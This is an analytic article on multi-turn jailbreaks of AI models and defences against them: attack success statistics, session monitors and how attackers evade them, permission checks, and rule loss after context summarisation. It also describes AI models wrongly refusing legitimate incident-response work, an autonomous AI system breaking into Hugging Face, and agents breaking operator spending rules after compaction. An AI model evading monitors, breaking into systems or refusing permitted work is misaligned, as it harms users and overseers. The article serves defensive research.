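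Conley and Chang tested models without the system prompts, content filters and other controls that operators add. They used success labels that Cisco's testing process had already assigned, without rechecking them. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That is reasonable, but the study can't show how much guardrails reduce risk.

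Help Net Security reports that in an earlier Cisco study of open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, including the testing software used in the study, so it benefits if customers worry about multi-turn attacks. That is a good reason for another group to repeat the test with its own goals and judge, though it doesn't make Cisco's figures wrong.

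### How precise is 11.16%?

A rate from a limited number of attacks is only an estimate. Conley and Chang report a margin of error for each model using the standard formula

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of independent attacks. The multiplier 1.96 gives a 95% interval, which would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test.

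Dividing 6,986 attacks among 15 models gives about 466 each. For Claude Opus 4.5, with *p* = 0.1116, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.1116 × 0.8884/466) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 points either way. The true rate would then probably lie between 8% and 14%.

But the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, with an average of 4.8 attacks in each. Attacks in the same conversation may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, every attack in a conversation has the same outcome, and the test provides only 97 independent results. The margin then becomes

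1.96 × √(0.1116 × 0.8884/97) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 points, which gives a range from about 5% to 17%.

The truth is probably between these cases. If ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same conversation, and conversations are about equally long, the first margin is multiplied by √(1 + 3.8ρ), where 3.8 is the average number of other attacks in the conversation. With ρ = 0.5, the margin is about 4.9 points.

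Some of the study's conclusions hold even with the widest margins. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in conversations than against single prompts, and GPT-5.4 had a higher multi-turn rate than Claude Opus 4.5. The order of the safest models is much less certain. The gap between Nova 2 Lite, at 7.89%, and Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance even if all the attacks were independent.

The same grouping affects what 11.16% means, because it is the share of attacks that succeeded, about 52 in all. If each success came from a different conversation, the attacker got something forbidden in about 54% of the conversations. If the successes came from as few conversations as possible, that share would be about 11%. An operator who wants to know how often a hostile session will succeed needs the share of conversations.

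Margins of error also matter for release decisions. Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if any of the three most successful prompt techniques, or any of the three weakest content types, gets more than 3 percentage points worse. They chose 3 points because the largest single-turn margin of error for any model was 2.11 points. But that margin is for all 2,006 prompts, and each technique accounts for only some of them. A technique with 100 prompts and a 37.5% success rate would have a margin of more than 9 points, so the rule would often hold back a release because of random variation.

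Their other threshold, a review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, is easier to defend because a review is less disruptive than a delayed release. It still wouldn't trigger a review of Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate was five times as high in conversations but only 9 points higher.

### What newer system cards report

Providers have since replaced many of the models in these studies. The best recent evidence often comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Developers know their own systems best, but they choose the tests and have an interest in good results.

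OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a multi-turn test in which automated attackers read Astra's answers and changed their approach in response. When the attackers were allowed *n* attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt would pass a 100-attempt test only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, although its training had not used these attackers. This suggests that the improvement goes beyond memorising known attacks.

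OpenAI switched off its production safeguards for this test, so the result applies to the model alone. Filters and other controls should make a live system harder to attack.

For instructions planted in outside content, the same card instead reports the average share of attacks resisted, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That gain of less than 4 points would raise the chance of resisting all of 100 independent attempts from about 2% to about 81%. When resistance rates are this close to 100%, comparing failure rates is more useful.

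OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers two related models. Both resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested, according to 鲍's Chinese news report on the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. This is better evidence than an improvement at a single budget, which the developer could have picked because it favoured the new models.

Results from Anthropic are more mixed. Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful prompts somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. Operators that use a different system prompt may not get that benefit.

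Changes to the tests can make scores from old and new cards hard to compare. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new kinds of attack, and found that the model performed comparably to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such updates are necessary, but a fair comparison requires running both models on the same version of the test.

Filtering the test cases can also change what a score means. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed jailbreak examples that all its models had consistently handled safely, because they no longer distinguished between models. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 examples and removes 900 easy ones. A model that fails 20 of the remaining 100 scores 80%, although it would have scored 98% on the full set. OpenAI also found that some apparent failures by one version of GPT-5.2 were errors by the automated grader.

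Outside testers can check how much a result depends on safeguards if the developer gives them access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of one model with different safeguards. When SecureBio asked for help evading biological screening, an early version without OpenAI's external filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

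SecureBio's result shows how misleading a figure can be when the configuration isn't reported, though it doesn't measure resistance to long conversations. The same model might have looked completely vulnerable or completely secure, depending on which version a tester used. A bare model's rate therefore can't substitute for the finished product's, or vice versa.

### A checklist for published rates

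The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* puts a success rate of 88% beside a claim about biological weapons. That figure is the overall rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, across every category of harm in the test, rather than a rate for biological weapons questions. The article also reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns.

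Asking the questions below would catch that mistake. The right-hand column gives the answers for the 11.16% figure. If a source doesn't state the budget or the judge, its success rate is evidence that an attack can work but a poor estimate of how often it will.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 at 11.16% |
|---|---|
| What is the rate a share of? | Attacks, with about five in each conversation |
| Which goals did the testers choose, and why? | A mix of harms, with many prompts chosen because they were hard to resist |
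| Could the attacker adapt? | Yes, between turns |
| How many turns, retries and restarts did the attacker have? | A reader needs these limits before comparing the rate with another study's |
| Who judged success, and did people check? | Cisco's own testing process; the study did not judge the results again |
| Which version and settings did they test? | The model alone, without an operator's system prompt or filters |
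| How large is the margin of error? | Between 3 and 6 points either way |
| Do people still use this model? | Anthropic has released several newer ones |
| Did the testers measure refusals of harmless requests? | The rate covers attacks only |
| Who ran the test, and what do they sell? | Cisco, which sells security products for AI |

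## Deciding how much of the conversation a monitor must see

A monitor on a live system has to work while the conversation is still going, using only the text the operator gives it, whereas a tester can read the whole attack after it ends. When the burglar asks the letting assistant where the plumber will collect the key to flat 4, the question looks routine if the monitor reads only that message. If it reads the whole session, it also finds the earlier questions about the plumber and the neighbour, but it would miss the connection if the burglar had asked those on other days.

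A monitor's observation scope is how much of the interaction it examines together. Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes: one turn, one session, and several linked sessions. A wider scope can reveal more attacks, but it costs more and exposes more of people's conversations. The operator therefore needs to know the narrowest scope that reveals each attack's purpose.

### Matching attacks to scopes

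The middle column follows Li and colleagues, except for the first row, which is there for comparison.

| Attack | Narrowest scope | What the monitor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | One turn | The request itself |
| Dialogue escalation | One session | Pirate scenes that grow angrier |
| Strategy refinement | Usually one session | The same goal returning by a new route after each refusal |
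| Trajectory branching | Linked sessions or branches | Three chats that all seek the same letter |
| Session splitting | Linked sessions | Five chats that yield one letter each |

If a user branches within a single chat, an application that saves only the final path loses the evidence in the other branches. When an attack combines several classes, the monitor needs a scope wide enough to cover all of them. By Li and colleagues' labels, the attack's purpose is visible within one turn for 6 of the 45 published methods, within one session for 28, and only across linked sessions or branches for 11.

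Li and colleagues argue for this matching but did not test it. They measured how often escalation and refinement succeeded, but ran no monitor at any scope. The argument is strongest for splitting, since no single session contains the whole goal, although one piece may look suspicious by itself. Their labels for the other classes are less firm. For example, they assign Crescendo session scope as an escalation method but turn scope as a refinement method.

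### Keeping a running score

A session monitor doesn't have to wait for the conversation to end. It can repeat four steps at every turn:

1. Score the latest turn in the light of the history.
2. Combine that score with a running estimate of risk.
3. Compare the estimate with set thresholds, and continue, warn, restrict or block.
4. Save the estimate for the next turn.

Li and colleagues recommend testing how early such a monitor acts and how stable its decisions are, as well as whether its final decision is correct.

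Kulkarni and Namer proposed an early version in 2025, Temporal Context Awareness. Its running estimate after turn *t* is

*R*ₜ = α*R*ₜ₋₁ + β*I*ₜ + γ*P*ₜ.

*I*ₜ is a language model's rating of the latest exchange. *P*ₜ adds up warning signs, such as a sudden change of subject or prohibited content. The Greek letters are weights. Kulkarni and Namer work through a single case, in which a story about robots nicknamed "immigrants" turns to trafficking. The estimate is 2.12 after the first exchange, above the warning threshold of 1.65, and 3.256 after the second, above the blocking threshold of 2.475. Weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 reproduce both estimates.

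The next table applies those weights to the burglar's questions, with invented ratings and no warning signs.

| Question | Rating alone | Estimate | Rating with history | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is the plumber coming? | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Does the neighbour in flat 4 have to be in? | 1 | 0.65 | 2 | 1.15 |
| Where will the plumber collect the key? | 1 | 0.70 | 4 | 2.35 |

Only the ratings that take the history into account trigger a warning. The formula can't make up for a rater that reads one message at a time, because with these weights, less than 3% of a turn's score remains after three more turns. If every exchange scored 3, the estimate would level off at about 2.14, which would trigger warnings but never a block.

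Kulkarni and Namer's design shows clearly how a running score works, but they give little evidence of how well it performs. They took 156 records from the 2024 collection of human attacks but report no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They found that errors of 10% to 15% in the weights and thresholds could cause too many false alarms or dangerous misses. The monitor added 120 to 150 milliseconds per turn.

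### What THRD adds

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing measurements. Its defence uses a language model to make three judgements: how risky the current message is, from 1 to 5; whether the history looks safe; and whether the assistant's last reply might help someone do harm. The two judgements about the past count fully when the current message scores 1 and not at all when it scores 5. THRD also adds a penalty if the risk score has not fallen over three turns. A low total gets a normal answer, a medium total a restricted answer, and a high total a refusal. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the session.

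Ma and colleagues compared it with PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single messages, which they reapplied at each turn. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench goals, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack and target | No defence | PROACT | SAGE | THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 63.5% | 86.2% | 4.0% |
| X-Teaming, Llama-3-8B | 86.7% | 47.4% | 17.5% | 1.6% |
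| Tempest, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Tempest, Llama-3-8B | 84.7% | 2.4% | 6.7% | 0.6% |

The X-Teaming results support session scope, as does a test in which Ma and colleagues removed parts of THRD on the Llama model. Without the judgements of the history and the last reply, X-Teaming succeeded 33.3% of the time, so rating the current message accounted for much of THRD's protection. Adding those judgements cut the success rate to under 2%. Even the reduced version kept a record of earlier refusals, so it wasn't purely a turn-level monitor.

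Tempest is harder to fit into Li and colleagues' scheme. They class it as a branching attack and give it the widest scope, yet PROACT stopped nearly all of it one turn at a time. With this defence, Llama refused 16.8% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 16.0% with no defence. A branching attack still has to send messages, and some of them reveal the attack. Operators should therefore test a narrow monitor against the attacks they are likely to face before adopting a wide one.

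Ma and colleagues also point out that THRD caught over 70% of X-Teaming attacks only at the second turn or later. This is weaker evidence for reading the history, because the second message may have looked suspicious by itself. The order of the history mattered little, as shuffling it raised Tempest's success rate by about half a percentage point.

THRD may detect the attack too late in conversations like the burglar's, because its formula uses the judgements of the history and the reply from the previous turn. If the questions look harmless until the last one, the alarm may come one turn after the assistant has said where the key is. To prevent this, the letting agency would need to judge the whole session, including the drafted answer, before sending that answer.

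The defence is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on one graphics card. Judging the history took most of that time. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation every turn does more work as the session grows. If each turn adds the same amount of text, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns' worth over a 20-turn session, compared with 20 for a monitor that reads each turn once. Saving the results of earlier processing can reduce this work.

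THRD refused 12.4% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts (such as one about killing a computer process) with Qwen and 18.8% with Llama, each 2.8 points more than with no defence. The test used single prompts, so it didn't measure how often THRD would interrupt a long, ordinary conversation. A false alarm there is worse because it ends the session. Ma and colleagues accept that this may be too strict for general-purpose systems. They also warn that an attack designed around THRD, or one that moves more slowly, might work better than the ones they tested.

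### Reading the question and answer together

Some monitors at AI laboratories cover more than one message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a longer text, or by getting the model to reply in code words that looked harmless when read without the prompt.

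The newer exchange classifier reads the model's reply as it is written, together with the text that prompted it, so it can catch a request whose parts are combined only in the reply. It doesn't connect separate sessions. The published results group all jailbreaks together, so they don't show how well the classifier handles attacks spread over many turns.

A larger classifier that read both sides of the conversation used 50% more compute than the old system. Checking in two stages reduced the compute needed. First, a linear probe does a simple calculation on the internal representations that the protected model has already produced. It sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In December 2025, the system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system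 would have refused 0.05%. The two-stage system used about 40 times less compute than the larger classifier alone.

There is weaker evidence that the exchange classifier is also harder to beat. Paid testers looked for attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system, 2 in 226,000 to the first exchange classifier and 1 in 198,000 to the final version. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so even if the first exchange classifier were no harder to beat, testers would find two or fewer about one time in five. More reassuringly, no tester found a method that worked on all eight questions in the final version, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

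### Linking sessions

Li and colleagues say that to catch a goal split across sessions, a monitor has to keep the partial aims and the answers and work out what they add up to. It can't compare every session with every other, because a million sessions make about 500 billion pairs. If those sessions came from 200,000 accounts with five sessions each, comparing only sessions from the same account would leave two million pairs.

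Accounts don't reliably identify people, though, because attackers switch between accounts and resellers share them. Location can also be misleading. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes five cases in which users got around regional blocks.

The letting agency would do better to link sessions by the flat they concern. For each flat, the monitor would list what the assistant has told anyone in the past two weeks and check whether the list reveals when the flat will be empty and how to get in. If a burglar used two phones, the answers to both would still appear in one list. This works because the agency knows what it is protecting. A general-purpose chatbot has no short list of targets to protect, so its monitor depends more on linking sessions by person.

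### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service has a million sessions of 20 turns each, and 100 of them are hostile. Its monitor catches 90% of the hostile sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless turns. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless session is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 1.98%.

The 999,900 harmless sessions therefore produce about 19,800 false alarms, compared with 90 true alarms from the harmful ones, so fewer than 1 in 200 alarms is correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would still leave about 2,000 false alarms.

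Real false alarms probably cluster, because a user whose work involves alarming words will use them repeatedly. In the extreme case, every false alarm would come from the same 0.1% of harmless sessions. The monitor would then flag about 1,000 harmless sessions, and about 1 flag in 12 would be correct. Operators should therefore measure false alarms per session as well as per turn. Kulkarni and Namer estimate that their monitor might warn or block in "only 2-5%" of exchanges. Even at 2%, about a third of 20-turn sessions would have at least one intervention if interventions were independent.

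A small operator may be able to handle the false alarms. If the letting agency's 2,000 monthly conversations each had 20 turns, the same monitor would produce about 40 false alarms a month, and staff could read them all. Reading the larger service's flags would take about 1,660 hours at five minutes each.

### What a second check has to achieve

The larger service can send flagged sessions to a slower, more accurate check before anyone acts on them. If this check keeps 90% of the true alarms, 81 remain. The table shows how many false alarms it would have to dismiss.

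| Share of final flags that are right | False alarms it may pass | False alarms it must clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 729 | 96.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 81 | 99.6% |
| 9 in 10 | 9 | 99.95% |

In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first stage flagged 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so the second stage confirmed about 0.9% of the flags. At that rate, the imagined service would have about 180 false alarms and 81 true ones, so roughly 3 flags in 10 would be right. The real share would probably be lower, because a first stage that flags 5.5% of traffic picks up many easy cases, whereas one that flags only 0.1% of turns leaves the second check with the difficult ones.

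A second check also adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked best. The letting agency can also look for a repair booking, which is better evidence than another model's opinion of the same words.

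The response to a flag should depend on how reliable the flag is. A flag that is right once in 200 times may justify a second check but not closing an account.

### Privacy and storage

The text takes up little space. If a turn and its reply fill two kilobytes, a million 20-turn sessions fit in 40 gigabytes. The risk of keeping the text matters more. A session monitor can discard its records when the session ends, but a monitor meant to catch the burglar has to keep answers for at least two weeks. That archive would hold what tenants had said about their health, money and holidays, so anyone who broke into it would learn which flats were empty.

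The agency can reduce the risk by keeping only what the monitor needs, such as the flat, the date and the kind of fact disclosed. It would then have less to show a tenant who disputed a flag, though. It should also know where the monitor runs, because a monitor hosted by another company receives a copy of every conversation it checks.

### Legitimate users who get blocked

In 2026, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal. The article doesn't report how many requests were blocked or whether one message or a whole conversation triggered the restrictions. A model may be unable to tell a disease researcher from an impostor by what they type, but a provider can check with the researcher's employer. The article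 is therefore too pessimistic in calling the conflict between preventing misuse and helping researchers "structural, not solvable".

What a user does outside the conversation can also count against them. The biologists Anthropic banned had evaded geographic restrictions and concealed the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, though Anthropic did not know their intentions. Such evasion and concealment are a stronger reason for suspicion than the subject alone, although someone in a blocked country may hide their location just to use the service.

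*Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives the clearest first-hand account of safeguards wrongly blocking a user. After an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, the company wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials inside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

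Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Cisco Talos called the problem a "safety penalty" and said the refusal had delayed Hugging Face's response. It suggested that security teams measure how often models refuse their work, and consider sending refused prompts to an unrestricted local model. Measuring refusals is sensible for any operator. An automatic fallback is riskier because a malicious insider could use it too. A person should therefore approve each switch.

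The investor David Sacks went further, arguing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. He cited a developer's claim that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. The availability of another model weakens the case for refusing to analyse a log. But the attacker was an OpenAI system. Willison (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model with its guardrails switched off, and he thinks the episode shows that unequal access to models is hurting defenders. The incident is therefore also evidence of what a capable model can do without guardrails.

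A monitor that read more of the conversation could have helped Hugging Face. An attack command looks the same whoever sends it, but the whole session might show that the user is sorting through a log of past events. An attacker could fake such a session, just as the people in the Cisco Talos logs claimed to own their targets. Reading more of the conversation reliably clears honest users only when some of the evidence is something the user can't write themselves, such as a contract with a known company.

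The operator also has to decide what a flagged user can still do. If a tenant were wrongly flagged for asking about keys, THRD's rule would have the assistant refuse every message they sent for the rest of the session, even a report that they smelled gas. The agency should exempt emergencies from any such rule and give flagged tenants a phone number that a person answers.

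## Limiting what a steered conversation can do

Monitors miss some attacks and catch others a turn too late, so the letting agency should also plan for a conversation in which the burglar has already deceived the assistant. If the assistant has accepted that the neighbour in flat 4 wants the plumber let in, whether the burglar gets a key depends on what the assistant can do. The agency should start with controls that work even when the assistant has been deceived, and rely on the assistant's judgement only for what those controls can't cover.

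### Checks outside the model

The application carries out the agent's requests, so ordinary code can check each one against fixed rules first. The agency's code might release a key only to a tradesperson with a booking, and only after the flat's tenant has agreed through their own login. This check doesn't use the conversation as input, so the burglar can't get past it by persuading the agent.

Similar rules can limit what the assistant reads. If its search tool returns only records for the logged-in tenant's flat, the neighbour's details never enter the context, so no series of questions can extract them, even over several sessions. This makes the assistant somewhat less helpful, because it can no longer tell a tenant when someone will fix the leak upstairs.

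The research system Progent checks every tool request against a list of permissions. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions during everyday tasks, and reported that the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Progent on part of the same benchmark with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

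| Kind of task | Successful attacks, without Progent | With Progent | Tasks completed under attack, without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| E-mail and calendar | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

Progent worked best in the banking tasks, where it cut successful attacks tenfold without reducing the work completed. In the e-mail and calendar tasks, the agent ignored the planted instructions even without Progent, so Progent prevented no attacks, and it halved the work completed. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because by default a second model writes the permissions and updates them as the task proceeds. An agency with five tools could avoid most of those extra calls by writing fixed rules by hand, but it would have to revise them whenever the assistant's job changed.

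An attacker might also persuade the second model to permit too much. When Narisetty and colleagues tried this, 2.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They suspect that disguising the instruction to fool the second model also made it less persuasive to the agent, so the low success rate may owe more to a weak attack than to a strong defence. They didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions, which no permission check would stop.

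Limits on amounts reduce the damage from permitted actions. A £100 limit on each compensation payment still lets a tenant collect £1,000 in ten requests, so the agency also needs a limit on the total for each tenancy. The code has to check the total and reserve the money in one step, or two simultaneous requests can both pass, as they did in Louck's tests of payment software. These limits inconvenience honest tenants with unusual needs, such as one whose pipe bursts on a Sunday and whose repair exceeds the limit.

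For steps that nobody can undo, such as handing over a key, the agency can require a person's approval. This works only if the person sees what they are approving. Nguyen and colleagues describe a button labelled "Update customer record" that hides a direct change to a live database. They also describe systems that go ahead if nobody answers in time, so an attacker can submit a request on a Friday evening and wait out a two-hour limit. They list these as possible failures and do not measure how often they occur, but the remedies are easy to adopt. The screen should show the exact action and some evidence from outside the conversation, and the system should refuse any request that nobody answers. The agency should also ask for approval rarely, so that the person still reads each request.

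### Keeping untrusted text away from the part that acts

Permission checks run after the model has chosen an action. CaMeL, another research design, keeps untrusted text from influencing that choice. *From Models to Services* (2026) explains that one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model reads untrusted text but can't choose tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

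Suppose a tenant asks the assistant to book the plumber for the time given in an uploaded letter. The program opens the letter, extracts a time and books the plumber for flat 2. An instruction in the letter to release the key to flat 4 would have no effect, because the program has no step for releasing keys, but the letter could still supply a false time.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was built to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as much text. Private data can still leak indirectly through at least two side channels, one of which is whether an error occurs. CaMeL also can't handle tasks in which untrusted text has to determine what the agent does next, such as "read this e-mail and do what the landlord asks". The usual solution is to ask the user to confirm, which brings back the problems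 of human approval.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so although it would protect tenants from instructions hidden in a stranger's letter, it wouldn't stop a burglar from typing on a tenant's phone to target the neighbour. The agency therefore needs permissions tied to the account to defend against multi-turn jailbreaks, however it handles documents.

Provenance labels, which record where each piece of text came from, allow a looser separation. A rule from the 1970s, named after the computer scientist Kenneth Biba, lowers a program's authority once it has read untrusted data. Under this rule, the assistant could read an uploaded letter and keep answering questions, but it couldn't release a key until someone with authority approved it. The rule works poorly in long conversations, because the assistant will eventually read something untrusted and lose its authority for the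 rest of the session.

Labels fail when the first one is wrong, as when a tenant pastes in a stranger's text and the software labels it as the tenant's own. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that the deployed version of FIDES, a labelling system, treats unlabelled text as trusted. The agency should treat such text as untrusted.

The protection also depends on whether code or the model enforces the labels. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains a model to obey only the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that this requires retraining and a changed interface, which may not be possible for customers of a closed model. The model can also disregard the separation. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test in which attackers who adapted to StruQ succeeded almost every time on one benchmark.

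Other designs isolate whole components. IsolateGPT runs each outside app in its own context, with a central hub passing messages between them. In the ChatGPT plugin study, such a hub could have kept the server password from the plugin that made PDF files. RobustRAG answers a question separately from each retrieved document and then combines the answers, so a limited number of corrupted documents can't change the result. With a simple majority vote over five documents, for example, two corrupted documents can't change an answer that the other three agree on.

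Memory needs the same treatment. The agency could keep a separate store for each tenant and save facts in fixed fields, such as "prefers mornings", leaving no room for an instruction. The assistant would then forget anything that didn't fit a field. The support for this is more reasoning than measurement, since Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks carried from one session to another. Isolation can also help the burglar who splits questions across sessions, because the assistant starts each session without its earlier answers. The monitor therefore needs its own record of what the assistant has disclosed, stored where the assistant can't read it.

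### What a signature proves

To sign a message, a sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those words. Signatures let the agency reject an impostor who uses a name like the plumbing firm's and detect a message that somebody altered on the way.

The signature shows who sent the message and that its wording hasn't changed, but it can't show that the content is true or safe. If the burglar deceives the plumbing firm by e-mail, the firm's real agent will sign the claim that the neighbour has agreed to a visit. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others through their normal communication. Valid signatures on those messages would only have made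 them look more trustworthy. Narisetty and colleagues therefore class the output of other agents as untrusted, along with web pages and files.

The agency should verify the plumbing agent's identity, but even then only let it propose times. Consent to enter flat 4 should come from the neighbour, through their own login. Signing messages also means that each partner has to guard its key and replace it if somebody steals it. Each message needs a date or serial number, or an attacker can resend an old one.

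### Shortening the conversation

In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* attributes the limits to confusion in very long chats and says the context had to be cleared after each session. According to the company's data, most people found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Microsoft soon allowed a sixth turn, and by June the limits were 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. In April 2024, Microsoft removed the limits on turns and daily chats for business customers of Copilot for Microsoft 365 (Microsoft, 2024).

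Microsoft introduced the original cap to improve answers, and it would have been a weak defence against attackers. The quiz player's 25 questions would fit into five sessions, using half the daily allowance. A cap does make finding a working attack take more effort, but it also hinders honest users with long tasks.

Clearing the history removes planted text, unless the application has already copied it into memory. It also removes earlier refusals, which seem to make later refusals more likely. Wei and colleagues found that unfinished attacks got further when the attacker restarted from a shortened history, so an automatic reset could sometimes help the attacker.

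An agent that works for hours can't stop after 30 turns, so its software compacts the context, usually by having a model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long tasks. Compaction has largely replaced short sessions as a way to keep the context manageable, but it introduces a new risk that the summary will leave out the operator's rules.

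In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, and later asked them to break it. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After the conversation was summarized once, the models broke it 30% of the time. They never broke it when the summary kept the rule, but did so 38% of the time when the summary dropped it. The violation rate for the spending limit rose by 43 percentage points. Rules that the models' training also supports, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, mostly survived. The operator's rules were at risk because the models had no other reason to follow them.

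The more often a conversation is summarised, the more of its rules are lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. For two of the models, task scores barely changed however early the summarising began, so an operator that measures only finished work wouldn't notice the loss. Asking the summariser to keep safety rules isn't enough. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found that a prompt asking for this preserved 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five.

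### Restating the instructions

Keeping a rule in the system prompt can prevent its loss, because many applications don't summarize that prompt. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was there. Violations also returned to zero when the application put the rule back word for word after each summary, which took about 47 tokens, although Chen reports cases where simple versions of this fail. A spending limit should still be set in the payment tool, where no summary can remove it.

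Putting a rule back ensures that the model can read it, but the model may still disobey. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested reminders on six open models under attack in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. Their software tracks how far the conversation has shifted the model's internal representations. When the shift passes a set threshold, the software adds a warning that identifies the passage responsible and tells the agent to refuse. Attack success fell from 84% to 25% on one benchmark and from 97% to 52% on another. The software detected every attack on the first benchmark, so the remaining 25% succeeded because the warning came too late or the model ignored it. The agents also became about 8% less willing to do harmless tasks on that benchmark. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't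 have.

Operators without that access can repeat instructions at intervals. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that reminders of the goal reduced drift in ordinary conversations. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), repeating the full description of a character worked slightly better than a general reminder to stay in character, though the paper describes this advantage as tentative. Neither study involved an attacker, so the results support using reminders to keep a model on task but provide little evidence that reminders keep it safe.

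### Training on conversations

Developers can also train the model to resist, most directly by collecting attack conversations, replacing the harmful replies with safe ones and training on the result. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) lists two such collections from 2025, XGuard-Train and SafeMTData, and notes that developers usually have to mix in ordinary helpful examples to keep the model from refusing too much.

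Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* that training a model on conversations covers only the attack strategies those conversations contain. They instead trained five open models without conversations, using 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe and an unsafe answer. The models learned to favour words that lead towards a refusal and to avoid the riskiest words in the unsafe answers. Across seven multi-turn attack methods, attacks succeeded 29% of the time on average, compared with about 52% for the best rival defence on each model, trained on the same requests.

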